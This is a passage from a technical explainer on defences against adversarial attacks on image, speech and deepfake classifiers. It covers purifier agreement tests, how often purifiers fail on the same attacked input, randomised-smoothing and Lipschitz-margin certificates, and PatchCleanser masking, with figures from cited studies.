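An operator who used only one of these purifiers would get a wrong answer on 20% of attacked pictures. If the three purifiers failed independently, the answer would be wrong for only 1.5% of the attacked pictures on which they all agree. With the shared cause, it is wrong for 18.1% of them, so adding two purifiers barely lowers the error rate.

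The failure rate of each purifier doesn't show how often they all fail on the same picture. If three purifiers each fail on 20% of attacked pictures, all three could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 20% of them. To find the actual share, an evaluator has to run all three on the same attacked pictures and count the joint failures.

Purifiers can be expected to share failures. The purified copies all go to the same classifier, so a weakness in the classifier affects every one of them. The purifiers may also use the same mechanism or have been trained on the same photographs. An attacker who knows about the test will look for a perturbation that gets through all of them, so purifiers that fail independently on ordinary attacks may still fail together on an adaptive one.

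With many classes, wrong answers may also differ. If one purified copy is classified as a fox and another as a deer, the test rejects the picture even though every purifier has failed. This helps the operator, but an attacker who targets a single wrong class removes much of the benefit.

### Speaker verification

A speaker verification system works like the gate, but compares voice recordings instead of pictures. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several purifiers for such a system, including their own, which mixes learned noise into the recording.

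The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. Guessing would give 50%. The system's reported equal error rate was 1.25% on unattacked recordings, and one standard attack raised it to 75.75%. PnP-Diff, a version of the paper's purifier, lowered it to 3.55%.

They then used the change in similarity score before and after purification to detect the attack. They set thresholds on clean recordings to give a false-alarm rate of 1%, and detected 93.4% to 96.6% of attacks, depending on the purifier. By the odds formula given earlier, a pass at the highest of these rates would divide the odds of an attack by about 29. Adding faint random noise to the recording detected 94.55% of attacks, almost the same as the 94.75% detected with a full diffusion purifier.

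The attack in that test was designed without accounting for the purifier. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues attacked the whole defended system, then measured the equal error rate on the resulting recordings with and without the purifier.

| Defence that the attack was aimed at | Unattacked recordings, with the defence | Attacked recordings, with the defence | The same attacked recordings, without the defence |
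|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.95% | 41.60% | 2.40% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30% | 53.30% | 1.20% |
| PnP-Diff | 1.75% | 11.15% | 14.60% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 9.35% | 2.70% |
| AudioPure (diffusion) | 2.90% | 10.40% | 8.60% |

On the recordings built against PnP-Gaussian, the defended system was slightly less accurate than guessing, while the undefended system was as accurate as on unattacked speech. An operator who always relied on the purified answer would therefore have done better on these recordings without the purifier, which is the danger that the follow-up to feature squeezing warned about.

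A before-and-after test might well catch these recordings, because the answer is usually right without the purifier and often wrong with it. Under the ordinary attack, however, the purified answer is usually the right one, so a disagreement gives the operator a reason to refuse but little reason to prefer either answer.

The recordings built against PnP-Diff are more worrying for the test because they caused errors both with and without the purifier, though the two error rates don't show whether the same recordings caused both sets of errors. Bai and colleagues did not run their detection test on any of the adaptive recordings, and the attack didn't try to keep the before-and-after change small. An attack that tried both to cause errors and to keep that change small could lower the detection rates a lot. SOAP relied on a similar comparison and offered almost no protection against an attack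 on the complete system.

Their results also suggest that added noise is one reason many purifiers work. Under an attack, the equal error rate was 3.85% when a diffusion purifier added noise and then removed it, and 4.05% when it only added noise. When the researchers left out the noise and kept only the slight scaling of the signal, the rate was 69.35%, the same as with no purifier. If noise provides most of the protection for speech, two purifiers that both add noise are more alike than they look, even if they remove it by different methods.

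### Deepfakes and ordinary JPEG files

A disagreement can also have a harmless cause. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) found this in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, which studies classifiers that label pictures of faces as real or fake. An attacker perturbs a fake so that the classifier labels it real. To detect such perturbations, Kim, Kim and Woo applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

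With 100 pictures in each group, the test separated fakes attacked to target one classifier, SigLIP+DINOv2, from unattacked fakes with an area under the ROC curve of 99.7%. The area fell to 83.4% when real photographs saved as JPEG files at quality 80, an ordinary setting, replaced the unattacked fakes. For a combination of classifiers, the area in the JPEG comparison was 53.0%, hardly better than guessing. The fall from 99.7% to 53.0% therefore reflects both the use of JPEG photographs and the move from a single classifier to the combination.

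The area under the ROC curve was often below 50% for classifiers that the attack had not targeted. For one of them, ForAda, it was 24.1% against unattacked fakes and 18.3% against JPEG photographs, so the filter score usually ranked the attacked pictures as more normal than the others. The test may work only when the targeted classifier computes the score, and an operator can't always know which classifier is the target.

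Kim and colleagues had run into the same problem with a larger agreement test. They cropped each picture in three ways, ran eight classifiers on the crops, and trained a program to recognise attacks from the resulting 24 changes in output. In the first trial the area was 98.1%, with false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of unattacked fakes. They then applied it to the pictures from a deepfake competition, estimating each picture's JPEG quality from the visible edges of the compression blocks:

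| Estimated JPEG quality | Pictures | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

Together, these rates come to about 27%. JPEG compression leaves fine patterns in a picture, and disrupting these patterns affects classifiers much as disrupting an attack does. Adding more classifiers and crops did not reduce false alarms, because the JPEG patterns affected them all.

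Some later versions did better. A program that combined the responses to three filters with the change in output reached 99.8% against JPEG photographs for one classifier, but its weights must be refitted for each classifier and each source of pictures. For another classifier, EFFORT, the median filter alone was enough. It reached 98% on the attacks the team had prepared for the competition and 81% to 89% on three other groups. After JPEG compression at quality 80, these figures dropped to between 58% and 79%, and at quality 70 or below no combination of filters gave a useful signal.

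The choice of score also made a large difference. For one simple classifier, the median filter changed the raw output by an average of 31.06 on attacked pictures and 0.85 on real ones. When Kim and colleagues converted the outputs to probabilities and back, rounding reduced the 31.06 to 0.30, below the value for real pictures. Probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1 hide large changes in the raw output, and final labels hide even more, so an operator who compares only labels may discard the best evidence available.

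A gate with one fixed camera can largely avoid the JPEG problem by calibrating on that camera's files. This doesn't work for a website that accepts uploads, because other software has processed its users' pictures an unknown number of times.

### Attacks that carry over from one purifier to another

Wang and colleagues' July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities provides the most direct evidence about shared failures. They attacked one diffusion purifier and then gave the same attacked pictures to eight others, without adapting the attack. It succeeded 80.4% of the time on average when the classifier without a purifier is included, and about 79.5% for the eight purifiers alone.

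The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, a quarter of the 16/255 that many such tests allow. All systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier, which had no adversarial training, and were tested on 500 images that they had labelled correctly before the attack. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label. The middle column shows an attack on the classifier alone for comparison.

| Purifier | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack prepared on another purifier |
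|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian filter | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Wang and colleagues don't report how often several purifiers failed on the same picture, but we can calculate limits from their table. Suppose the operator uses a mean filter, JPEG compression and DiffPure. The attack fails against them on 5.8%, 17.8% and 36.4% of the pictures, respectively. Even if these were all different pictures, they would add up to only 60%, so all three purifiers fail on at least 40%. This joint failure rate would be about 49% if failures were independent, and it can't exceed 63.6%, the failure rate of DiffPure alone. For the attack that targets only the classifier, the joint failure rate is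 at most 6.0%, and would be about 0.4% if failures were independent. A vendor who tested only with that attack could easily conclude that when one purifier fails, another will usually work.

Adding a weak purifier to a strong one helps very little against such an attack. DiffPure alone fails on 63.6% of the pictures, and together with the mean filter it still fails on at least 57.8%, a reduction of at most 5.8 points. The mean filter's errors on clean pictures also cause extra refusals.

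A shared classifier is not enough to make an attack carry over from one purifier to another. Wang and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 with every purifier to isolate the purifier's effect, and a second experiment tested whether the attacks succeed everywhere mainly because they exploit that classifier. Attacks prepared on the mean filter succeeded every time against the Gaussian filter but only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure and 8.8% against ContrastDiff. The sensitivity maps also overlap for every pair of purifiers, which fits the view that the purifiers leave similar weak spots. Using a different classifier with each purifier might still reduce joint failures, but this experiment didn't test that.

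The second experiment also shows that purifiers don't always fail on the same inputs. An attack designed for a weak filter will mostly fail against a diffusion purifier, so the labels predicted after each will tend to differ. But an attack designed for a diffusion purifier also defeats the filters, so attackers have good reason to target the diffusion purifier.

These figures don't measure the share of attacks that would pass an agreement test, because the attack could cause any wrong label, and different purifiers might give different wrong labels among ImageNet's thousand classes. Wang and colleagues also left detectors out of their study because they expect a detector to behave like a separate classifier and not to share the weaknesses of purifiers in the same way. That is plausible for a detector with its own network, but less convincing for an agreement test, whose result depends entirely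 on the purifiers' answers. Until someone runs the attack against such a test, the high joint failure rates are the best available indication of how often it would fail.

### Agreement between differently trained models

If purifiers share too many weaknesses, an operator could look for agreement between systems that have less in common, such as an ordinary classifier and a robust one trained on attacked images. Wang and colleagues attacked an ordinary and a robust version of ResNet-50, which have the same architecture, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. A simple attack on the ordinary version fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and an attack on the robust version fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

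Nirala, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *AlignFix*, found that an ordinary classifier and a robust one tend to agree more when the input is moved slightly towards its correct class. Their defence first moves the input slightly towards the class that the ordinary classifier predicts, using both classifiers to decide how. If the two then agree, it accepts their answer. If they don't, it uses the robust classifier's answer for the original input.

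*AlignFix* claims success against black-box attacks, including attacks that use many queries and attacks prepared on another model. An attacker with a copy of both classifiers could search for a perturbation that misleads them together. The low transfer rates between the classifiers don't rule this out, because they only show what happens when the attacker prepares for one of them. *AlignFix* always gives an answer, so it uses agreement only to choose between answers, not to warn the operator about the input.

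Research on language models takes the idea further, by comparing models from different developers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and a second model read the answer without writing one of its own. At each word or part of a word, the second model gives a probability to what the first one wrote. With T such pieces and probabilities q₁ to q_T, the measure is

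perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log q_t)

which is low when the second model finds the answer unsurprising. If it gives three pieces probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.16. If the last one is 0.02, because the first model has named the wrong year for example, it rises to about 4.1. The first model may have been completely certain of that year, in which case its own uncertainty gives no warning.

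On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the second model's perplexity separated wrong answers from right ones with an average area under the ROC curve of 73%, compared with 59% for the first model's own entropy. Perplexity did better for 12 of 15 pairs of models. The largest gain among the selected results was for two models of the same size, OLMo-7B and Qwen-7B, where perplexity scored 89.6% and entropy 50.3%. Gorbett and Jana found no link on MMLU between how well perplexity worked and how much the models differed in ability, and suggest that differences in how the models were built matter more.

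The advantage did not hold for a small Llama model on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where the model's own entropy gave an area of 80.4% and its perplexity under Qwen-7B gave 68.8%.

These results support the independence premise for ordinary mistakes. Models with different training often make different mistakes, so an operator can expect a second model to catch some of the first one's. However, the study did not test attacks, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment discussed earlier, a strong attack on one classifier even made it agree more often with a second one. The operator therefore has no reason to assume that a second model will catch a deliberate attack.

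### What agreement supports

When all the answers match, the operator can be certain only that the classifier's answer for that picture is stable under the transformations he tried, with the random numbers they used. Unlike accuracy, this can be established for a single input without a label. It can also be useful to an operator who wants to know, for example, whether replacing one purifier with another would have changed past decisions.

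Agreement between the labels of the purified copies is very weak evidence that the input is unaltered. The labels also agree when a perturbation is too weak to change any of them, or strong enough to change them all to the same wrong one. Agreement also doesn't show that any copy has been restored to the clean image, because the copies may differ from each other by far more than the attacker's budget and still get the same label.

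Agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct either. If the classifier mislabels an unattacked photograph, it will often mislabel the purified copies too, because they show the same scene. A gate operator would then see three matching answers and couldn't detect the error from them.

Agreement between purifiers is evidence that an input is harmless to the extent that the purifiers fail independently. Someone who measures how often they fail together can calculate how strong that evidence is. In the worked example, agreement reduced the chance that an attacked picture was harmful from 20% to 1.5% in one case and to 18.1% in the other. An operator who doesn't know which case applies can rely only on the smaller reduction, and an adaptive attacker might remove even that.

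A vendor who offers agreement as evidence should therefore attack the complete system, including the comparison, and report how often all the purifiers gave the same wrong answer without a flag. The vendor should also report how many clean pictures, including compressed ones, the system refused. This test covers only the attacks the vendor tried. Agreement can be proof only when the copies are versions of the picture with different parts masked and the attacker can change only a small patch.

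## Certificates that an attack could not have changed the answer

Agreement between purifiers is evidence that an attack did not change the answer, but it is not proof, because they may all fail on the same picture. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a given input, within a stated budget, could have changed the system's answer. It covers every attack within that budget, including ones not yet invented, and the operator can compute it for a live picture without knowing the true label.

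### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. It replaces the classifier's single answer with a vote over many noisy copies of the picture. This is the procedure that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify the copies and note the most common answer.
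2. Make 100,000 more noisy copies and count how many get that answer.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the answer. The chance that p is too high is at most 0.1%.
4. If p is 1/2 or less, refuse to answer. Otherwise give the answer together with the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The smoothed system then gives the same answer for every picture whose ℓ2 distance from this one is less than R. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 0.50, 1.28 for p = 0.90 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

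The gate can use this method with "open" and "refuse" as the two possible answers. Suppose that σ is 0.25 and that 90,300 of the 100,000 noisy copies open the door. After the allowance for chance, p is about 0.90, and

R = 0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32

The proof works because moving a picture a short distance moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a move. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and even there the answer keeps a probability of

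Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.20 could lower the probability from 90% to about 69%, and one of length 0.32 could lower it to 50%, at which point the majority might change.

The theorem holds for any classifier, even a random one, so each noisy copy can go through a purifier before the classifier labels it. The certificate then covers the vote of the whole system, whatever the purifier does to the pictures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) studies a version that uses a diffusion model as the purifier.

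Smoothing also needs a classifier that copes with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for an earlier method that adds uniform noise and certifies an ℓ1 radius, which limits the total size of all the changes to an input. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the system correctly labelled and certified 69.8% of test images if the classifier had trained on noisy images. Without that training, the figure was 10.2%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

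### What the radius shows about a received picture

The operator computes R around the picture that arrived, x', rather than the clean original, x. If the attacker moved the picture by less than R, x lies inside the certified region and the smoothed system gives the same answer for both, so the input is harmless in the sense defined earlier, F(x') = F(x). The operator doesn't need x, as a direct check would, but has to assume how far it is from x'.

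A certificate does not show that the picture is unaltered, since every perturbed version inside the region gets the same answer. It also does not show that the answer is correct, since a system that opens the door for everybody would get a certificate for every picture. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled only 67% of clean test images correctly. A certificate for one of the other images would correctly guarantee that perturbations inside the region could not change the answer, but that answer would be wrong.

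The ambiguous images described earlier can have certificates too. If x' lies halfway between a clean image of class A and a clean image of class B, and its certified radius covers both, the system must give both the same label and so mislabel at least one of them.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the common description of R as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. R is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest picture with a different answer, and if the received picture is itself adversarial, that nearest picture may be the clean one. An attacker who moves a picture by a distance of 1.0 could make the classifier give the wrong answer on 90% of the noisy copies, and the operator would compute the same R of 0.32 as before.

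Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate carries no information about whether somebody has attacked the input, and that only a missing certificate is a reliable signal. This is right about tampering, but too pessimistic for an operator who can justify a limit ε on the size of an attacker's perturbation. If a perturbation within that limit changes the smoothed classifier's answer, the original picture has a different answer and lies within ε of the altered one, so the altered picture cannot have a valid certified radius R greater than ε. Accepting only pictures with R above ε therefore excludes every successful attack within the limit, apart from sampling errors. Cullen and colleagues grant that the guarantee holds for attackers who stay within the certified distance. They advise showing radii only to people with trusted access, because attackers can use them to guide a search.

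### How far 0.32 reaches

An ℓ2 radius of 0.32 allows an attacker to change a single pixel value by about 82 steps out of 255. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value can change by only about 1.5 steps, compared with 8 under the usual ℓ∞ budget.

Cullen and colleagues give the general rule. In a picture with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to

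R / √d

An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The required radius grows with resolution. If the gate's face pictures measured 112 × 112 pixels, the budget of 0.03 in Wang and colleagues' tests would allow perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 5.8, about 18 times the radius in the example. Small rotations and shifts can also change a picture by a large ℓ2 distance, even though a person would hardly notice them.

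More noise gives larger radii, but it also hides more of the picture. These are Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results from 2019, with the best σ for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Correct on clean images | Correct with a certificate at this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

The last column, like robust accuracy, is an average over labelled images. Robust accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy under attack, but this column is a lower limit because no attack within the radius can push accuracy below it.

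The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote gives an R of only about 0.95, because no one can prove from a finite number of copies that p is exactly 1. With 1,000 copies, the 90.3% vote in the gate example would support a p of about 0.87 and an R of about 0.28.

The 0.1% chance of error applies to each picture, attacked or not. If a million pictures include 1,000 attacks, the operator should expect at most about one false certificate among those attacks. The risk grows if attackers can try as often as they like.

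Computing one certificate took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A vote over 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, but the system refused to classify 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures because the vote was too close. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network near the input, and reports computing certificates nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing does.

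### Certificates from the margin

A different kind of certificate needs no noise. Let q be the margin, the gap between the classifier's highest score and its second-highest. Suppose somebody has proved that the scores, taken together as a list, can never change by more than L times the change in the picture. L is a Lipschitz bound. In the ℓ2 norm, the answer cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

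R = q / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 accounts for changes that lower the highest score and raise the second-highest at the same time. If the scores are 5.2 for "cat" and 3.1 for "dog", q is 2.1. With L = 1 the radius is about 1.5, and with L = 10 it is about 0.15.

This takes a single run of the network and has no sampling error, but L is hard to find. For ordinary networks, the provable bounds on L are so large that R is close to zero. Developers can design networks to have a small L, but these tend to be less accurate on clean pictures. Cullen and colleagues note that Lipschitz methods can be ten times as fast as smoothing, but often give smaller radii. They also describe interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of every value through the network layer by layer. It requires special training and a lot of memory, so it suits only fairly small networks.

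An operator can filter inputs by these radii, as with those from smoothing, but again loses some clean pictures near class boundaries.

### A certified detector from October 2026

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from what an attack has to achieve. It must first use up the clean picture's margin q(x) to reach the boundary, and then build a new margin q(x') for the wrong class. With a valid Lipschitz bound, the two together are limited:

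q(x) + q(x') ≤ √2 · L · ε

The operator doesn't know q(x), but q(x) cannot be negative. So if the received picture has a margin above √2 · L · ε, no perturbation within the budget can have changed the answer. The detector refuses all other pictures. It therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, including attacks by someone who knows the detector. It does not show whether a picture contains a perturbation that left the answer unchanged.

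The guarantee is complete only if L is valid for all inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested that case on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network whose design fixes L at 1. For ordinary networks they estimate L near each picture from altered copies. The table compares the two cases, using the estimating detector that certified more attacks on ImageNet:

| ℓ2 budget | SortNet, CIFAR-10: clean pictures refused | ResNet-50, ImageNet: clean pictures refused | ResNet-50: successful attacks refused | ResNet-50: successful attacks refused with a certificate |
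|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 9.4% | 99.7% | 63.8% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 23.7% | 99.6% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 32.8% | 99.3% | 80.4% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 53.5% | 99.8% | 76.3% |

SortNet refused 100% of successful attacks at every budget, as the proof requires. But at a budget of 0.5 it also turned away more than half of the clean pictures. (The paper's discussion gives 35–41% for the fully certified detector, but those figures belong to the versions that estimate L.)

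Zhang and colleagues also report that their rule refuses 10.5% of clean pictures at a budget of 0.1, while a rule based on SortNet's own certified radius refuses 22.0%. The formulas don't account for this difference, because the margin is below √2 · L · ε exactly when the margin radius is below ε. The difference may come from how SortNet's radius was computed.

The last column of the table gives the share of successful attacks in a test that were certified, not the share of pictures for which the operator gets a proof. An attack counts as certified if the estimate of L was large enough for that pair of attacked and clean pictures. Checking this requires the clean original, so an operator with a live picture can't tell whether the condition holds.

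The certified share also depends on the attack. On ImageNet, at a budget of 0.1, the share fell from 63.8% to 11.6% when the attacker knew the detector, although the detector still refused 99.0% of the successful attacks. A more cautious estimate of L raised the share to 92.6%. Across the tests, such estimates increased refusals of clean images by as much as 7.3 percentage points and roughly doubled the running time. For ordinary networks, the detector has strong test results, but its guarantee cannot be verified for a particular image.

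The two versions that estimate L are fairly fast, taking 0.19 and 0.42 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 3.76 seconds for randomised smoothing with 512 noisy copies. Used as a filter, smoothing rejected 17% of clean ImageNet pictures at a budget of 0.1 and all of them at 1.0. It had to reject them all at 1.0 because, with 512 copies, σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% chance of error, it cannot certify a radius above about 0.55.

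In the same comparison, the smoothing filter caught only 34% of successful attacks at a budget of 0.1. This does not violate the certificate's guarantee, because Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the ordinary classifier's answer, while the certificate covers the majority vote. An operator who relies on the certificate has to use the vote's answer.

These budgets are very small. The common ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 6 for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, sixty times the smallest budget in the table. Zhang and colleagues' ℓ∞ version caught every attack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but refused 90.5% of clean pictures. Training the classifier on attacked images helped more, reducing the share of clean pictures refused at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%.

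### The "purification success rate"

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, propose a filter for classifiers whose parameters are secret. They train a surrogate model to copy the secret classifier's answers, then apply randomised smoothing to the surrogate. The filter passes an input to the secret classifier only if the smoothed surrogate certifies it. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 noisy copies per picture, the certified share of all inputs, which they call the "purification success rate", was close to 100% without added noise and above 90% at other noise levels.

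The rate measures how often the surrogate's vote was clear enough to certify a picture, so a surrogate that gave every picture the same label would score 100%. "Admission rate" would be a better name, because the current one suggests that the system removed a perturbation from more than 90% of the pictures. Certified pictures pass through unchanged, and the rate involves no comparison with a clean original. A high rate on clean pictures is useful because it means that the filter rejects few of them, but on attacked pictures it shows only that the filter lets most of them in.

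The rate also depends on what counts as certified. In Li and colleagues' procedure, a picture passes if the leading answer's share of the votes exceeds a threshold. With σ = 0.25, a true vote share of 52% corresponds to a radius of about 0.013, far too small for any realistic attack budget ε. An operator would need to know what share of pictures have a radius above ε. That share could be much lower than 90%.

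A more serious problem is that the certificate applies to the smoothed surrogate, while the secret classifier gives the answer. The surrogate's accuracy was 92.74% when the original's was 93.01%, but similar averages don't show that the two agree on an attacked picture. A perturbation could change the secret classifier's answer without changing the surrogate's vote, and the filter would then admit the picture with a valid certificate. The operator could avoid this by using the smoothed surrogate's answer.

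When Li and colleagues tested their defence, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks had success rates below 20%, but ℓ∞ attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time against most versions. Yet their table of certified accuracy lists 49.20% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.00. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius covers every possible image, so a classifier certified there would have to give all images the same label and could be right on only about 10% of CIFAR-10. The table must use some other scale, so its ℓ∞ radii cannot be read as shares of the pixel range.

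### Masked copies and small patches

These certificates are poorly suited to printed stickers, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount. Defences against such patches assume that the attacker controls every pixel within one small square, anywhere in the picture, and nothing outside it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers the picture with one mask at a time and classifies each masked copy. The masks are positioned so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

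According to *PatchCURE* (2023), if the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to guarantee that one of them covers the whole patch. For a 32 × 32 pixel patch on a 224 × 224 pixel picture, about 2% of its area, the masks could be 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart. This requires six positions in each direction, or 36 masks.

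One of the 36 copies then contains none of the attacker's pixels, so it is identical to the copy that the same mask would make from the clean original. If all 36 copies get the same label, the classifier also gives that label to the clean original with the same part hidden. Comparing purifiers requires the assumption that they rarely all fail together, whereas here the position of the masks guarantees one copy that the attacker cannot influence, however much he knows about the defence.

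If the copies disagree, PatchCleanser tries different second masks on each copy whose label differs from the majority. Suppose a patch makes most copies of a dog picture come out as "cat", while one copy gives "dog" and another "fox". If the first mask on the "dog" copy hides the patch, the label will normally stay "dog" under all the second masks, and the system returns "dog". The "fox" copy still contains the patch, so one of the second masks will hide it and change the label, and the system drops "fox". If no minority label survives, the system returns the majority label. The earlier Minority Reports defense could only raise an alarm, so an attacker could force it to refuse every time.

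For a full certificate, the system checks every pair of masks, which takes 666 runs of the classifier with 36 masks. Xiang and colleagues apply this check to labelled test images and make no promise about individual pictures in use. They need the label to show that the answer is correct. But the same check can show that a live picture is harmless without one:

1. Every pair of masks on the received picture gives the same label, y.
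2. One mask hides the whole patch. Any pair that includes it produces the same copy from the received picture as from the clean original.
3. On the original, the copy under that mask would therefore get y and keep it under any second mask. A copy with another label would change to y when that mask was added, so the system would drop it.
4. The system would give y on the clean original too.

As with smoothing, y can still be wrong, for example if the classifier mistakes the dog for a wolf in every copy.

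On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly. For 62.1% of clean images, the label was both correct and certified against a square patch covering 2% of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for images with one label. It also notes that larger patches require larger masks and that more masks require more checks.

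The proof does not hold if the patch is larger than the operator assumed, or if the attacker changes pixels all over the picture. Xiang and colleagues also analyse other shapes and two patches at once, but the operator has to choose masks for those cases in advance. At the gate, a mask large enough to cover a sticker could also hide an employee's eyes. The masked copies might then disagree even on an untouched picture, in which case the system could not certify it.
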